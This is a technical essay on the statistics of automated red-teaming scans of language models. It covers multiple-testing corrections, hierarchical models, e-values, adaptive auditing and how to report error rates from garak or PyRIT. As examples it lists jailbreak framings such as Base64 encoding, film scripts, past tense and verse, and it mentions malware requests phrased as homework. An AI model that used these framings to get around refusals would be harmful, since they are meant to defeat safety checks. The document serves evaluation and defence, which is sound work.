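Categories fixed in advance can still be the wrong ones, as in the scattered arrangement. Many taxonomies sort prompts by type of harm, such as fraud or hate speech, but a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with topic. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, and found that one shared factor dominated across types of harm. If a model fails to refuse requests disguised in a particular way, sorting prompts by attack technique would group those failures together, while sorting by topic would scatter them.

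Other results suggest more structure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77%. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested models on adversarial questions in Chinese. The rate of unsafe answers varied between risk categories, and the weakest categories differed from model to model. The first two studies looked for patterns across many responses or models, so they do not show where a particular model's failures will cluster.

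*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) matches harm categories across benchmarks by name, but notes that prompts under the same label may measure different things. Anyone combining several prompt collections in a scan should therefore read some of the prompts before merging categories such as "privacy".

An operator who has scanned an earlier version of the model can use those results to see which probes tend to fail together, and set the categories before the next scan. This is valid because the new responses don't influence the choice. Without earlier results, attack technique is a reasonable starting point, since probes with the same technique often share templates. If there is no good reason to expect failures to cluster, plain Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice.

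### Estimating all the rates together

A hierarchical statistical model uses the same tree for a different purpose. Instead of deciding which pairs to list, it estimates all their hit rates together and lets each category's results inform the estimates for its pairs. A simple version for pair *i* in category *c* is

*y*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ),

logit(*p*ᵢ) ~ Normal(μ_c, σ²),

μ_c ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

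Here *y*ᵢ is the number of hits in *n*ᵢ responses and *p*ᵢ is the true hit rate. The logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), converts a rate into a number without upper or lower limits. Logits within a category vary around that category's average, μ_c, with spread σ, and the category averages vary around an overall average, μ, with spread τ. The program estimates these averages and spreads from the data. A Bayesian version also needs a prior for each, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen beforehand.

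The estimates move from the observed rates towards the category averages, an effect called shrinkage. To calculate an example by hand, we can replace the normal distribution within a category with a beta distribution. Suppose a category averages 5% and its pairs vary by about two percentage points. This has the same effect as adding 100 responses with five hits to each pair's data, so the estimate for a pair is (hits + 5)/(responses + 100).

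| Observed result | Observed rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hits in 20 | 15% | 6.7% |
| 15 hits in 100 | 15% | 10.0% |
| 150 hits in 1,000 | 15% | 14.1% |

The less data a pair has, the more its estimate depends on the category average. If that average were 11% and carried about as much weight as the pair's own data, 15 hits in 100 would give an estimate of 13%.

Shrinkage counteracts exaggeration in the worst results because it pulls extreme rates furthest. If the statistical model describes the true rates correctly, its estimates are right on average, even for the pair the analyst picked because it looked worst. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) say in *HiBayES* that such models need no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything simultaneously.

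That claim is reasonable for the estimates but does not provide the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee. An analyst can get something similar by calculating, for each pair, the probability that its true rate is at or below the benchmark. The average of these probabilities over the listed pairs estimates the share of false discoveries in the list. If three listed pairs have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 6%, the estimate is 3%. This estimate is only as accurate as the assumed distributions, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg needs no assumption about how the true rates vary.

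### NIST AI 800-3 and HiBayES

Two government bodies have recently promoted these statistical models for AI evaluation. One is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. A scan needs the same distinction because attackers won't use only the scanner's prompts.

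Keller and colleagues tested generalised linear mixed models, a family that includes the model above, on simulated data and on 22 language models' results from three benchmarks. These were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). The mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of accuracy on all questions like those in the benchmarks, but the mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals. They also require more assumptions than simple averages, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

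The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on word problems about tables than on logical fallacies, but the word problems varied more in difficulty. In a scan, separating the two kinds of variation would show whether hits are concentrated in a few prompts, as comparing hit@1 with hit@5 does.

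HiBayES is a method and free software package from the UK AI Security Institute. Luettgau and colleagues first applied it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reading and reasoning benchmarks, with 257 to 3,498 questions each. They then tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task.

On most GAIA tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, much as a prompt in a safety scan may succeed every time or never. An ordinary binomial model describes this pattern poorly. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that this version fitted better. A scan with five responses per prompt should use a similar model to account for clustering. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters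 for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, and found that the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

One of the decision rules in HiBayES is risky for a scan. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A very small sample for one model produces a wide interval that easily contains the other model's, so a lack of data can look like evidence that an update changed nothing.

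Neither project tested its method on an adversarial scan with hundreds of pairs and low hit rates. But researchers have fitted related models to safety data. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) used a Bayesian mixed-effects model to study how attack success depended on language, technique and harm category.

### How a model can hide a real failure

Shrinkage assumes that the pairs in a category resemble each other. An isolated real failure violates this assumption, and the statistical model may treat it as chance variation. This risk depends mainly on σ, the spread within categories.

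Luettgau and colleagues compared two language models using a statistical model whose prior for σ puts 95% of its weight below 0.2. Their benchmarks had enough questions to outweigh this prior, but a scan may not. If a category averages 5% and σ is 0.1, a pair with 15 hits in 100 gets an estimated rate of only 5.5%, and even 150 hits in 1,000 gives 8.9%. With σ at 1, the estimate for 15 hits in 100 would be about 14%. The data can raise the estimate of σ, but a single unusual pair has little effect against such a narrow prior.

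*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that simple averages can cause a related problem by hiding weaknesses in specific domains when results are combined at higher levels of a hierarchy. An operator can reduce both risks by choosing a wide prior for σ, or a distribution that allows occasional outliers, and by printing the observed rate beside every estimate. It also helps to simulate a scan with one planted failure and check that the statistical model finds it.

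A cautious way to combine the two approaches is to use the tests to choose which pairs to list and the model to estimate how often those pairs fail. A pair selected by the tests then stays on the list even if its estimated failure rate is low, and new responses can show whether it is an isolated failure or noise.

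## Scans that choose new tests from earlier results

The corrections so far assume that the list of tests was fixed before the scan. In some red-teaming tools, an attacking model instead reads the target's responses, writes new prompts aimed at whatever looked weak, and stops when it succeeds or the budget runs out. Human testers do the same. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often assemble only 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way what to test next and when to stop. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but it makes ordinary p-values and corrections unreliable.

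### How the choices create errors

A scanner that forms its hypotheses after seeing the responses has run more tests than it reports. Suppose a scan of many prompts produces five hits, and the scanner describes each prompt by 50 independent traits, such as whether it is polite or mentions software. Each trait applies to half of the prompts. Even if the hits are random, there is an 80% chance that all five share at least one trait. The scanner may then report that the model fails on polite requests, with a p-value of 1/32, or 3.1%. This finding would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. But when a language model reads the prompts and looks for a pattern, nobody knows how many traits it considered, so the correction can't be calculated.

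Stopping at the first success inflates the measured attack success rate. If the true hit rate is 5% and the scanner stops after its first hit, it might record one hit in two responses or one in 40. Averaged over many scans, the recorded rate is about 16%, more than three times the true rate.

Rerunning a scan until it passes causes the opposite error, missing a real problem. A pair with a true hit rate of 10%, twice the benchmark rate, has a 55% chance of reaching 10 hits in 100 responses and being flagged. If a team runs the scan up to three times, the pair has an 83% chance of passing at least once.

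### Looking repeatedly at growing data

An analyst can also make a false discovery with a single hypothesis by checking the p-value while responses are still coming in. Suppose the analyst is testing a harmless pair from the example scan, with a true hit rate of 5%, and reports it as soon as its p-value is 0.05 or less, otherwise continuing to 100 responses.

| When the analyst checks | Chance of a false discovery | False discoveries among 270 harmless pairs |
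|---|---|---|
| Once, after 100 responses | 2.8% | 7.6 |
| After every 20 responses | 8.6% | 23 |
| After every response | 18% | 48 |

Each check is another chance for a false finding, and the analyst never retracts an early finding. In the last row, the first response alone contributes five percentage points, because one hit in one response has a p-value of exactly 0.05.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that repeated testing of this kind is certain to produce a false finding, given enough data. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) simulated 10,000 comparisons between two identical versions of a product, each with a success rate of 10%. With repeated checks of an ordinary test, the share of false findings approached 100%. A method designed for planned checks kept it at 5%, but only up to a sample size fixed in advance.

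If the analyst plans the number of checks in advance, a Bonferroni correction is enough. *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) points out that *d* checks at level α can produce a false finding with probability up to *d* × α, so five checks at 1% each keep the total within 5%. An analyst who doesn't know the number of checks can start at 2.5% and halve the level each time, which keeps the total within 5%, but the later checks soon become too strict to find anything.

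*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that each separate test keeps its stated error rate, and that the higher rate applies to a different claim about the whole series of tests. That is correct, but an automated scan reports a failure if any check crosses its threshold. Such a report is a claim about the whole series, so its readers need the error rate for the series.

### Explore first, then confirm on fresh responses

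The simplest remedy is to divide the budget in two:

1. Explore freely with the first part. The scanner can use any method to choose prompts, and its p-values don't count as evidence.
2. Write down a short list of hypotheses. For each one, fix the set of prompts it covers, the detector, the benchmark rate and the number of responses.
3. Draw new prompts from each set and test every hypothesis once on the new responses.
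4. Apply an ordinary correction to the whole short list, including the hypotheses that did badly.

The new responses had no influence on the choice of hypotheses, so it does not matter how many ideas the scanner considered during exploration. Suppose a scanner has 3,000 requests, spends half on exploration, and proposes ten hypotheses, leaving 150 new responses to test each one. With a benchmark of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires 16 hits to confirm a hypothesis, and the scan has about a 95% chance of confirming a pattern with a true hit rate of 15%.

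If a hypothesis fails and the scanner rewrites it, the new version needs another set of responses. The method also wastes some evidence, because responses from exploration don't count in the later test, even if they showed a pattern very clearly. For a team that has a moderate number of candidates and can easily generate more responses, these drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of a procedure that anyone can check.

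### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values let a scanner carry evidence from one round to the next. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a number calculated from the data that is never negative and that, if the null hypothesis is true, averages no more than one. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as are small p-values.

An e-value can be read as the result of a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the statement that a model's hit rate is at most 5%. One possible bet triples the money after each hit and multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, after each harmless response. If the true rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is

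0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average. At lower rates, the gambler loses. If the true rate is 15%, the money tends to grow.

Under the null hypothesis, the gambler's expected amount is never more than $1, so the chance of holding $20 or more at any given point is at most 5%. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is also at most 5%, however long the gambler plays. The analyst can therefore check the e-value after every response and report a failure as soon as it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% significance level.

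In this bet, 10 hits in 100 responses give an e-value of 2.7, and 12 hits give 30. A single planned test requires only 10 hits, so being free to look at the results at any time requires two more hits.

The bet is fair only if past responses don't change the chance of the next hit. Repeated responses to one prompt violate this condition. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the expected multiplier for the response after a hit is 2 instead of 1. The scanner should collect one response per prompt or treat all responses to a prompt as one result.

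### Multiplying evidence over rounds

If each round uses new responses, the scanner can multiply the e-values from successive rounds, like a gambler who bets the money left from the last round. The scanner may choose the next bet after seeing earlier results, as long as the bet's expected multiplier, given all earlier rounds, is at most one. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) contrasts this with p-values, whose guarantee can fail when the test depends on observations from earlier rounds.

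Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that even an e-value of 3 is useful, because a later experiment can build on it. They also give formulas for converting between the two measures. An e-value *e* becomes the p-value 1/*e*. In the other direction, one common formula is

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1),

where the analyst chooses κ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 0.5/√0.01, or 5. Two rounds with p-values of 0.01 give 25, which passes the limit of 20. Each conversion loses information, though. Turning the 5 back into a p-value gives 0.2, not 0.01.

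### Benjamini-Hochberg with e-values

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values, and the result is known as e-BH. For *K* hypotheses and a false discovery rate of *q*:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Give the e-value at rank *k* the limit *K*/(*k* × *q*).
3. Find the lowest position in the list at which the e-value reaches its limit, and report that hypothesis and all those above it.

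Suppose an adaptive scanner tests five hypotheses about when a model complies with harmful requests. It runs more rounds for some hypotheses than for others, uses new prompts in every round, and converts the p-values with κ = 0.5. The target is 10%.

| The model fails on requests that are | P-values by round | E-values by round | Product | Limit | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded in Base64 | 0.0025, 0.0025 | 10, 10 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
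| Part of a film script | 0.0025, 0.0625 | 10, 2 | 20 | 25 | No |
| Written in the past tense | 0.04, 0.04, 0.028 | 2.5, 2.5, 3.0 | 18.7 | 16.7 | Yes |
| Written in verse | 0.04, 0.36 | 2.5, 0.83 | 2.1 | 12.5 | No |
| Very long | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 10 | No |

The scanner reports the first three. The list includes the film script even though it misses its own limit, as can happen with ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg. The past-tense finding is based on three moderate results, none convincing alone. The two abandoned hypotheses still count towards *K*, because removing them after seeing their results would make the limits too low.

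Unlike the p-value version, e-BH keeps its guarantee under any dependence between the hypotheses. If the report contains *R* findings, every reported e-value is at least *K*/(*R* × *q*). Each false finding makes up 1/*R* of the report, which is therefore at most its e-value times *q*/*K*. Under the null hypothesis the e-value averages at most one, so each harmless hypothesis adds at most *q*/*K* to the false discovery rate. Averages can be added even when the e-values are dependent, so the total for *K*₀ harmless hypotheses is at most *q* × *K*₀/*K*.

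The e-BH procedure suits adaptive scans, in which the result of one test often determines which hypothesis the scanner tests next. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH still controls the false discovery rate when the data determine how the scanner divides its samples and when it stops.

### What the flexibility costs

The e-BH procedure usually makes fewer discoveries than ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it rejects too few hypotheses. Wang and Ramdas also expect p-values to have more power when the assumptions behind them are true.

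In the example scan, if the analyst uses the bet described above for each of the 300 pairs and applies e-BH at 10%, the usual cut-off is 14 hits. The scan then finds about 20 of the 30 real failures, compared with 25 under ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg, even though the bet assumes the correct failure rate of 15%. If the analyst instead converts p-values to e-values, the scan finds about 16 failures with κ = 0.1, where the usual cut-off is 15 hits, and only a handful with κ = 0.5.

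An analyst with a fixed list of 300 pairs has little reason to accept these losses, unless the tests are strongly dependent in a harmful way. E-values are more useful when the scanner will return to the same hypothesis several times, or when the number of rounds is not known in advance.

### When an adaptive scan finds nothing

Stopping is also a problem when a scan looks clean. Zhou and colleagues separate two statements a tester might want to reject. The first is that the system has no weak spot, meaning it performs well enough on every group of inputs above a certain size. The second is that this particular tester will find a weak spot within a set budget. Rejecting the second means the system passed this audit, but it shows that the system is robust only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any weak spot.

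In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave a model a weakness in chemistry. Testers who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the weakness and passed the model. An adaptive tester using e-values detected it more often. A tester who already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only about 15 to 25 observations.

They also audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The adaptive tester was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. This is a more favourable case than most safety scans, because people had already labelled all the notes.

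In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If eight kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.8%. They developed an upper limit on this probability that stays valid when developers check it after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, their limit was tighter than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checks.

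The basic method requires test sessions that resemble real use, though an extension allows for a known difference between them. Adversarial scans deliberately use unusual prompts, and attackers will search for new ones, so a low limit from ordinary use gives little reassurance about a determined attacker.

### Google DeepMind's test of automated discovery

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often adaptive methods report failure patterns that do not exist. They distinguished a pattern from a single failure example, such as one reply that contains malware. A pattern is a prediction about how the model will behave on a whole class of prompts, for instance that it will write malware for more than 20% of requests phrased as homework. An example can be genuine even if no pattern exists, and they counted only false patterns.

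The researchers gave language models a budget of 400 to 900 queries and asked them to find patterns in another model. In the two text tasks, they looked for dishes whose recipes were shorter in English than in French, and for contested topics on which the target model used no hedging words. The three image tasks concerned whether cats came out orange, whether people appeared right-handed, and whether the target model could complete a symmetrical pattern.

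Five methods reported patterns without any statistical test. Self-report queried the target model about its own behaviour. Uniform probing spread its queries over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing put more queries into fewer categories. The last two methods chose new queries based on earlier responses, and one of these, the investigator agent, also kept a log of everything it had seen. The table gives average false discovery rates before and after the researchers added a testing step.

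| Method | Text, no test | Text, tested | Images, no test | Images, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

Averaged over all the tasks, the rates without tests ranged from about 40% to over 80%, and on some individual tasks they reached 100%. The rate depended as much on the discovering model as on the method. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. One image model's self-report gave its accuracy on dense or complicated patterns as well below 90%, but the model succeeded on 99 of 100 new patterns of this kind.

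The testing step used the explore-then-confirm plan, in which each method used half its query budget to find hypotheses and half to test them with new queries. The researchers converted the p-values to e-values and applied e-BH with a 10% target. This brought false discovery rates close to or below the target in most cases, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same budget, partly because they had half as many queries for exploration. The rate for self-report on images was 19%, so the guarantee can fail in practice. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

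### How DISCO recovers some of the losses

Ordinary e-BH requires the number of hypotheses, or an upper limit on it, before the scan starts. With 900 queries in batches of 30, a scanner could test up to 30 hypotheses. An isolated finding then needs an e-value of 300 at a 10% target. If the scanner tests only 12, an e-value of 120 would have been enough for a fixed list of that size.

The analyst can't put in 12 afterwards, because a scanner might stop proposing hypotheses as soon as a harmless one had a lucky result. The limit would then be lowest when a false finding was most likely to pass.

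DISCO, the algorithm that Madras and colleagues propose, restricts the scanner so that it can use the actual number. In each round, the scanner picks an old hypothesis or proposes a new one, tests it on a new batch, and multiplies its e-value. Two rules apply:

- The scanner stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a fixed ceiling, 50 in the language-model experiments, or after three rounds.
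- When choosing what to test next, the scanner sees only a rough band for each e-value, such as "moderate evidence". It doesn't see the target model's responses.

Because of the second rule, the number of hypotheses reveals nothing about a harmless hypothesis's exact e-value beyond its band. The first rule limits the chance that a harmless hypothesis reaches the ceiling. If e-BH runs at level α, the false discovery rate is at most

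α × *A* + *K*_max × *H*,

where *A* is the average final e-value of a harmless hypothesis that stayed below the ceiling, *H* is the chance that a harmless one reaches it, and *K*_max is the largest possible number of hypotheses. The analyst estimates *A* and *H* by simulation and lowers α if necessary.

The simulation also requires that the p-values of harmless hypotheses follow a known distribution and that the target model's response depend only on the current prompt, which excludes models that remember earlier conversations. If the distribution is unknown, *H* could be as high as 1/50. With 30 hypotheses, the second term alone would then be 60%, making the guarantee nearly useless.

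DISCO made 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar procedure with a fixed upper limit on the number of hypotheses made 4.4 and 4.1, and the investigator agent with tests made 3.0 and 2.4. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less. These averages mostly combine two versions of the algorithm, one of which had access to exact e-values and summaries of the responses. The version without this access did better on the text tasks, with 8.9 true discoveries against 5.3.

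DISCO made fewer true discoveries than the untested investigator agent on the symmetry task, about one per run compared with more than two. Each batch there used 50 of the 400 queries, which left only eight rounds. A simpler rule, reporting every hypothesis whose e-value passes 10, did about as well as DISCO overall and had few false discoveries. But that rule does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate, and its rate exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were rare. Real failures may be similarly rare in a well-trained model.

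### How far the measured rates apply

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues tested each reported pattern by trying to reproduce it with 100 new queries. They estimated the share of false patterns by applying Storey's estimator to the resulting p-values. As a check, they also counted every pattern with a p-value above 0.05 as false. This check can misclassify small but real effects. If a behaviour occurs 12% of the time and the benchmark is 10%, a test with 100 queries has only about a 14% chance of confirming it. The two measures mostly agreed on average, so this problem does not explain false discovery rates of 40% or more.

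The rates measured by replication reflect errors from chance and overinterpretation better than scoring errors from detectors, because the same kind of model proposed the patterns, wrote the new queries and created the detectors for checking them. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for prompts generated in a particular way.

The tasks concerned recipe lengths and cat colours rather than malware or private data, and none used a standard vulnerability scanner. Figures such as 40% or 93% therefore don't transfer to garak's fixed probes. The results are more relevant to AI agents that explore a model and then summarise its weaknesses. Until someone evaluates such agents on safety failures, any pattern they report should count as a hypothesis to test on new prompts, even when every example they quote for it is real.

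## Writing the error rates into the report

A reader can judge a list of 26 failures only if the report explains how the analyst produced it. The list may come from a corrected scan of 300 probe-detector pairs, or it may contain the worst 26 lines of an uncorrected one, and the two lists look alike.

### What a reader needs to know

A report should begin with the claim and the benchmark rate. Without them, readers of "The model failed 26 tests" can't tell whether each test had a single hit or a hit rate above the benchmark. The report should also explain why the analyst chose that benchmark and confirm that the analyst set it before the scan.

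The claim also depends on what counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many didn't state their criteria, but took them from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge prompts. It then scored the same model outputs with eight evaluators. The choice of evaluator and cut-off changed the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, so it doesn't show how often rankings change.

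The report should list every pair in the scan, including those that passed or crashed. Without the full list, readers can't check the correction for multiple tests. A p-value of 0.004 is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests, but not for 300. Crashed pairs need their own entries because a report that lists only failures makes a crash look like a pass.

The report should list the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt separately, because extra responses to the same prompt add less information than new prompts. *evalci* cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated sampling were more than three times as large as those evaluators usually report. The report should also give the model version, temperature and system prompt, since any of these can change the hit rate.

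For each detector, readers need the version, threshold, sensitivity and false-positive rate. They also need the number of labelled responses behind the two rates, because a rate based on 20 labels is very uncertain. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends publishing the confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect verdicts for each class, so that readers can recalculate every measure. Its checklist also includes the rule used to set the threshold and the data used to apply it. An analyst who tries several thresholds on the scan itself and reports only the one with the most hits has run more tests than the report shows.

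The phrase "corrected for multiple testing" is too vague because, in the example scan, a pair with 12 hits usually counts as a finding under Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% but never under Bonferroni at 5%. The report should include the method, the level, the family of tests and whether the analyst chose that family before seeing results. Publishing the uncorrected p-values lets readers apply a different correction.

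Every rate needs a confidence interval, reported with its confidence level and method. Two hits in 20 responses and 100 hits in 1,000 are both 10%, but the exact 95% interval is 1% to 32% for the 20 responses and 8% to 12% for the 1,000. Evaluators often leave intervals out. In the studies of AI in hiring examined in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability.

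Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion when they compare intervals by eye. In the earlier comparison of two model versions, the intervals for 10 and 18 hits in 100 overlap, yet the paired test gives a p-value of 0.029. Arawjo warns against judging differences by whether error bars overlap. His evalstats software calculates an interval for each difference and widens these intervals so that they hold for all comparisons at once.

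The report should state which findings the team retested on new responses or checked by hand, including those that failed. The hit rate for a confirmed finding should come from the new responses alone, because selection inflates the original rate. If a report omits this information, readers should treat every finding as an unconfirmed lead.

### Probes with no hits

A clean result also needs an error rate. If a probe produces no hits in *n* independent responses, the highest hit rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence is

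1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a probe finds no failures in 100 responses, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0%. A two-sided 95% interval would end at 3.6%. If the limits must hold for 300 probes at once, the Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/300, which raises the one-sided limit to 8.3%.

Both figures are limits on the hit rate, but a detector misses some failures. If it catches 70% of them, dividing the limit by 0.7 gives a limit on the true failure rate, so 3.0% becomes 4.2%.

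| Responses without a hit | Hit rate, one probe | Failure rate, one probe | Hit rate, all 300 probes | Failure rate, all 300 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The single-probe limit is valid for a probe chosen before the scan, but it can fail for one that someone picks out afterwards because it had no hits. In the example scan, the 270 harmless pairs all have a true hit rate of 5%, and one or two of them will produce no hits by luck. The single-probe limit for those pairs would be 3.0%, which is below their true rate, while the joint limit of 8.3% is correct.

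Pooling the probes gives a much lower figure, but it applies only to the average hit rate across probes. If all 300 probes are clean, the scan has 30,000 responses without a hit, and the average hit rate is at most 0.01%. One probe could still have a hit rate of 2%, because that would add less than 0.007 percentage points to the average. Such a probe has a 13% chance of producing no hits in 100 responses.

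These limits depend on assumptions that the report should state:

- **The responses are independent.** If the 100 responses came from 20 prompts and the five responses to a prompt always agreed, the single-probe limit would be 14%.
- **The detector's sensitivity is known and applies to this probe.** If the 70% came from catching 35 of 50 labelled failures, the true sensitivity could be as low as 55%, and the 4.2% would become 5.3%.
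- **The prompts represent the attacks that the claim covers.** A clean result on old jailbreaks doesn't limit the success of new ones.
- **The model and its settings are the same as in the product.**

The independence assumption is hard to check when a probe produces no hits, because there is no way to see whether hits cluster. The analyst has to take the within-prompt correlation from similar probes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting both the exact limit for the actual number of responses and a limit from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. With 20 prompts, five responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial limit is 6.4%. Putting the equivalent 33 independent responses into the exact formula would give 8.6%, but the paper advises against this shortcut because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

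The same paper provides a template for reporting clean results, which evaluators fill in for each model and category of harm. One entry is a positive control, a test in which the failure should appear. For example, the operator could run the probe on a model without safety training. If the probe finds nothing there either, its prompts or its detector may not work, so its clean result on the product is not evidence that the product is safe.

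The template also asks how strongly the clean result counts against the weakness:

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*,

where *q*₁ is the hit rate if the model has the weakness and *q*₀ is the rate if it does not. With *q*₁ at 5%, *q*₀ at 0.5% and 100 responses, the ratio is about 0.01, so a clean result is about a hundred times less likely from a model with the weakness. With *q*₁ at 1%, the ratio is 0.6, and the clean result says almost nothing. For failures too rare to detect with any affordable number of responses, the paper recommends declaring that clean results cannot certify the model and naming the other evidence that the evaluator relies on.

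### What garak and PyRIT record

A garak scan already provides much of this information. Its report file stores every attempt and marks whether the scanner sent the prompt, received a response and scored it. For each pair of probe and detector, the file gives the number of passes, scored outputs and outputs that the detector could not score, which garak calls "nones". The hit@k entries also give the number of prompts.

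The "nones" matter because the scanner leaves them out of the total. If 40 of 100 outputs have no score and the other 60 are clean, the upper limit on the hit rate is 4.9%, compared with 3.0% if all 100 were scored and clean. The 4.9% limit also assumes that the unscored outputs resemble the scored ones, which may be false if, for example, long harmful answers are more likely to cause an error.

The detector's error rates are harder to find. Garak keeps them in a separate file that changes when the developers re-evaluate the detectors, so an analyst should copy the relevant rates and the evaluation date into the report. The report should also identify any interval that garak calculated without error rates.

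Users can also recalculate the intervals in an old report. The recalculation tool changes only the data file, so anyone who forgets to regenerate the HTML page will publish two sets of intervals for one scan.

PyRIT discloses more about its scoring, printing a judge's measured performance, if available, beside the attack results. Song explains that when a user requests a new evaluation of a judge, the tool reuses the stored figures only if the labelled dataset and the definition of harm have not changed. But readers also need the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which accuracy and F1 do not provide.

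Neither garak's reporting guide nor Song's article mentions a correction for multiple tests. The analyst has to add the benchmark rate, the p-values, the correction and the results of any retest. For a garak scan, the stored attempts are enough to calculate the p-values.

### What published guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft of NIST AI 800-2, which the agency opened to public comment from January to March 2026. The draft covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents, and one of its three parts is about analyzing and reporting results.

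According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft separates random variation in a model's outputs from variation due to the choice of test items. The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may miss the effects of prompt format and other conditions. It advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers ask NIST to add the variation between runs, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, but they do not ask for guidance on multiple testing.

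Ten governments and the institutes they support published guidance for independent evaluators in July 2026. The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, but much of its advice applies to automated safety scans. It recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, compare automated judges with human judgements on a representative sample, and keep the logs of both the judge and the tested model. It also recommends recording the model version, provider and code version.

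The network considers it a common and serious mistake to adjust an evaluation using the same items used for the final result. It also describes preregistration (fixing the research plan before collecting data) as best practice. For a scan, the plan should include the family of tests and the correction applied across them, but the network's advice on designing, running and debugging evaluations does not mention multiple testing.

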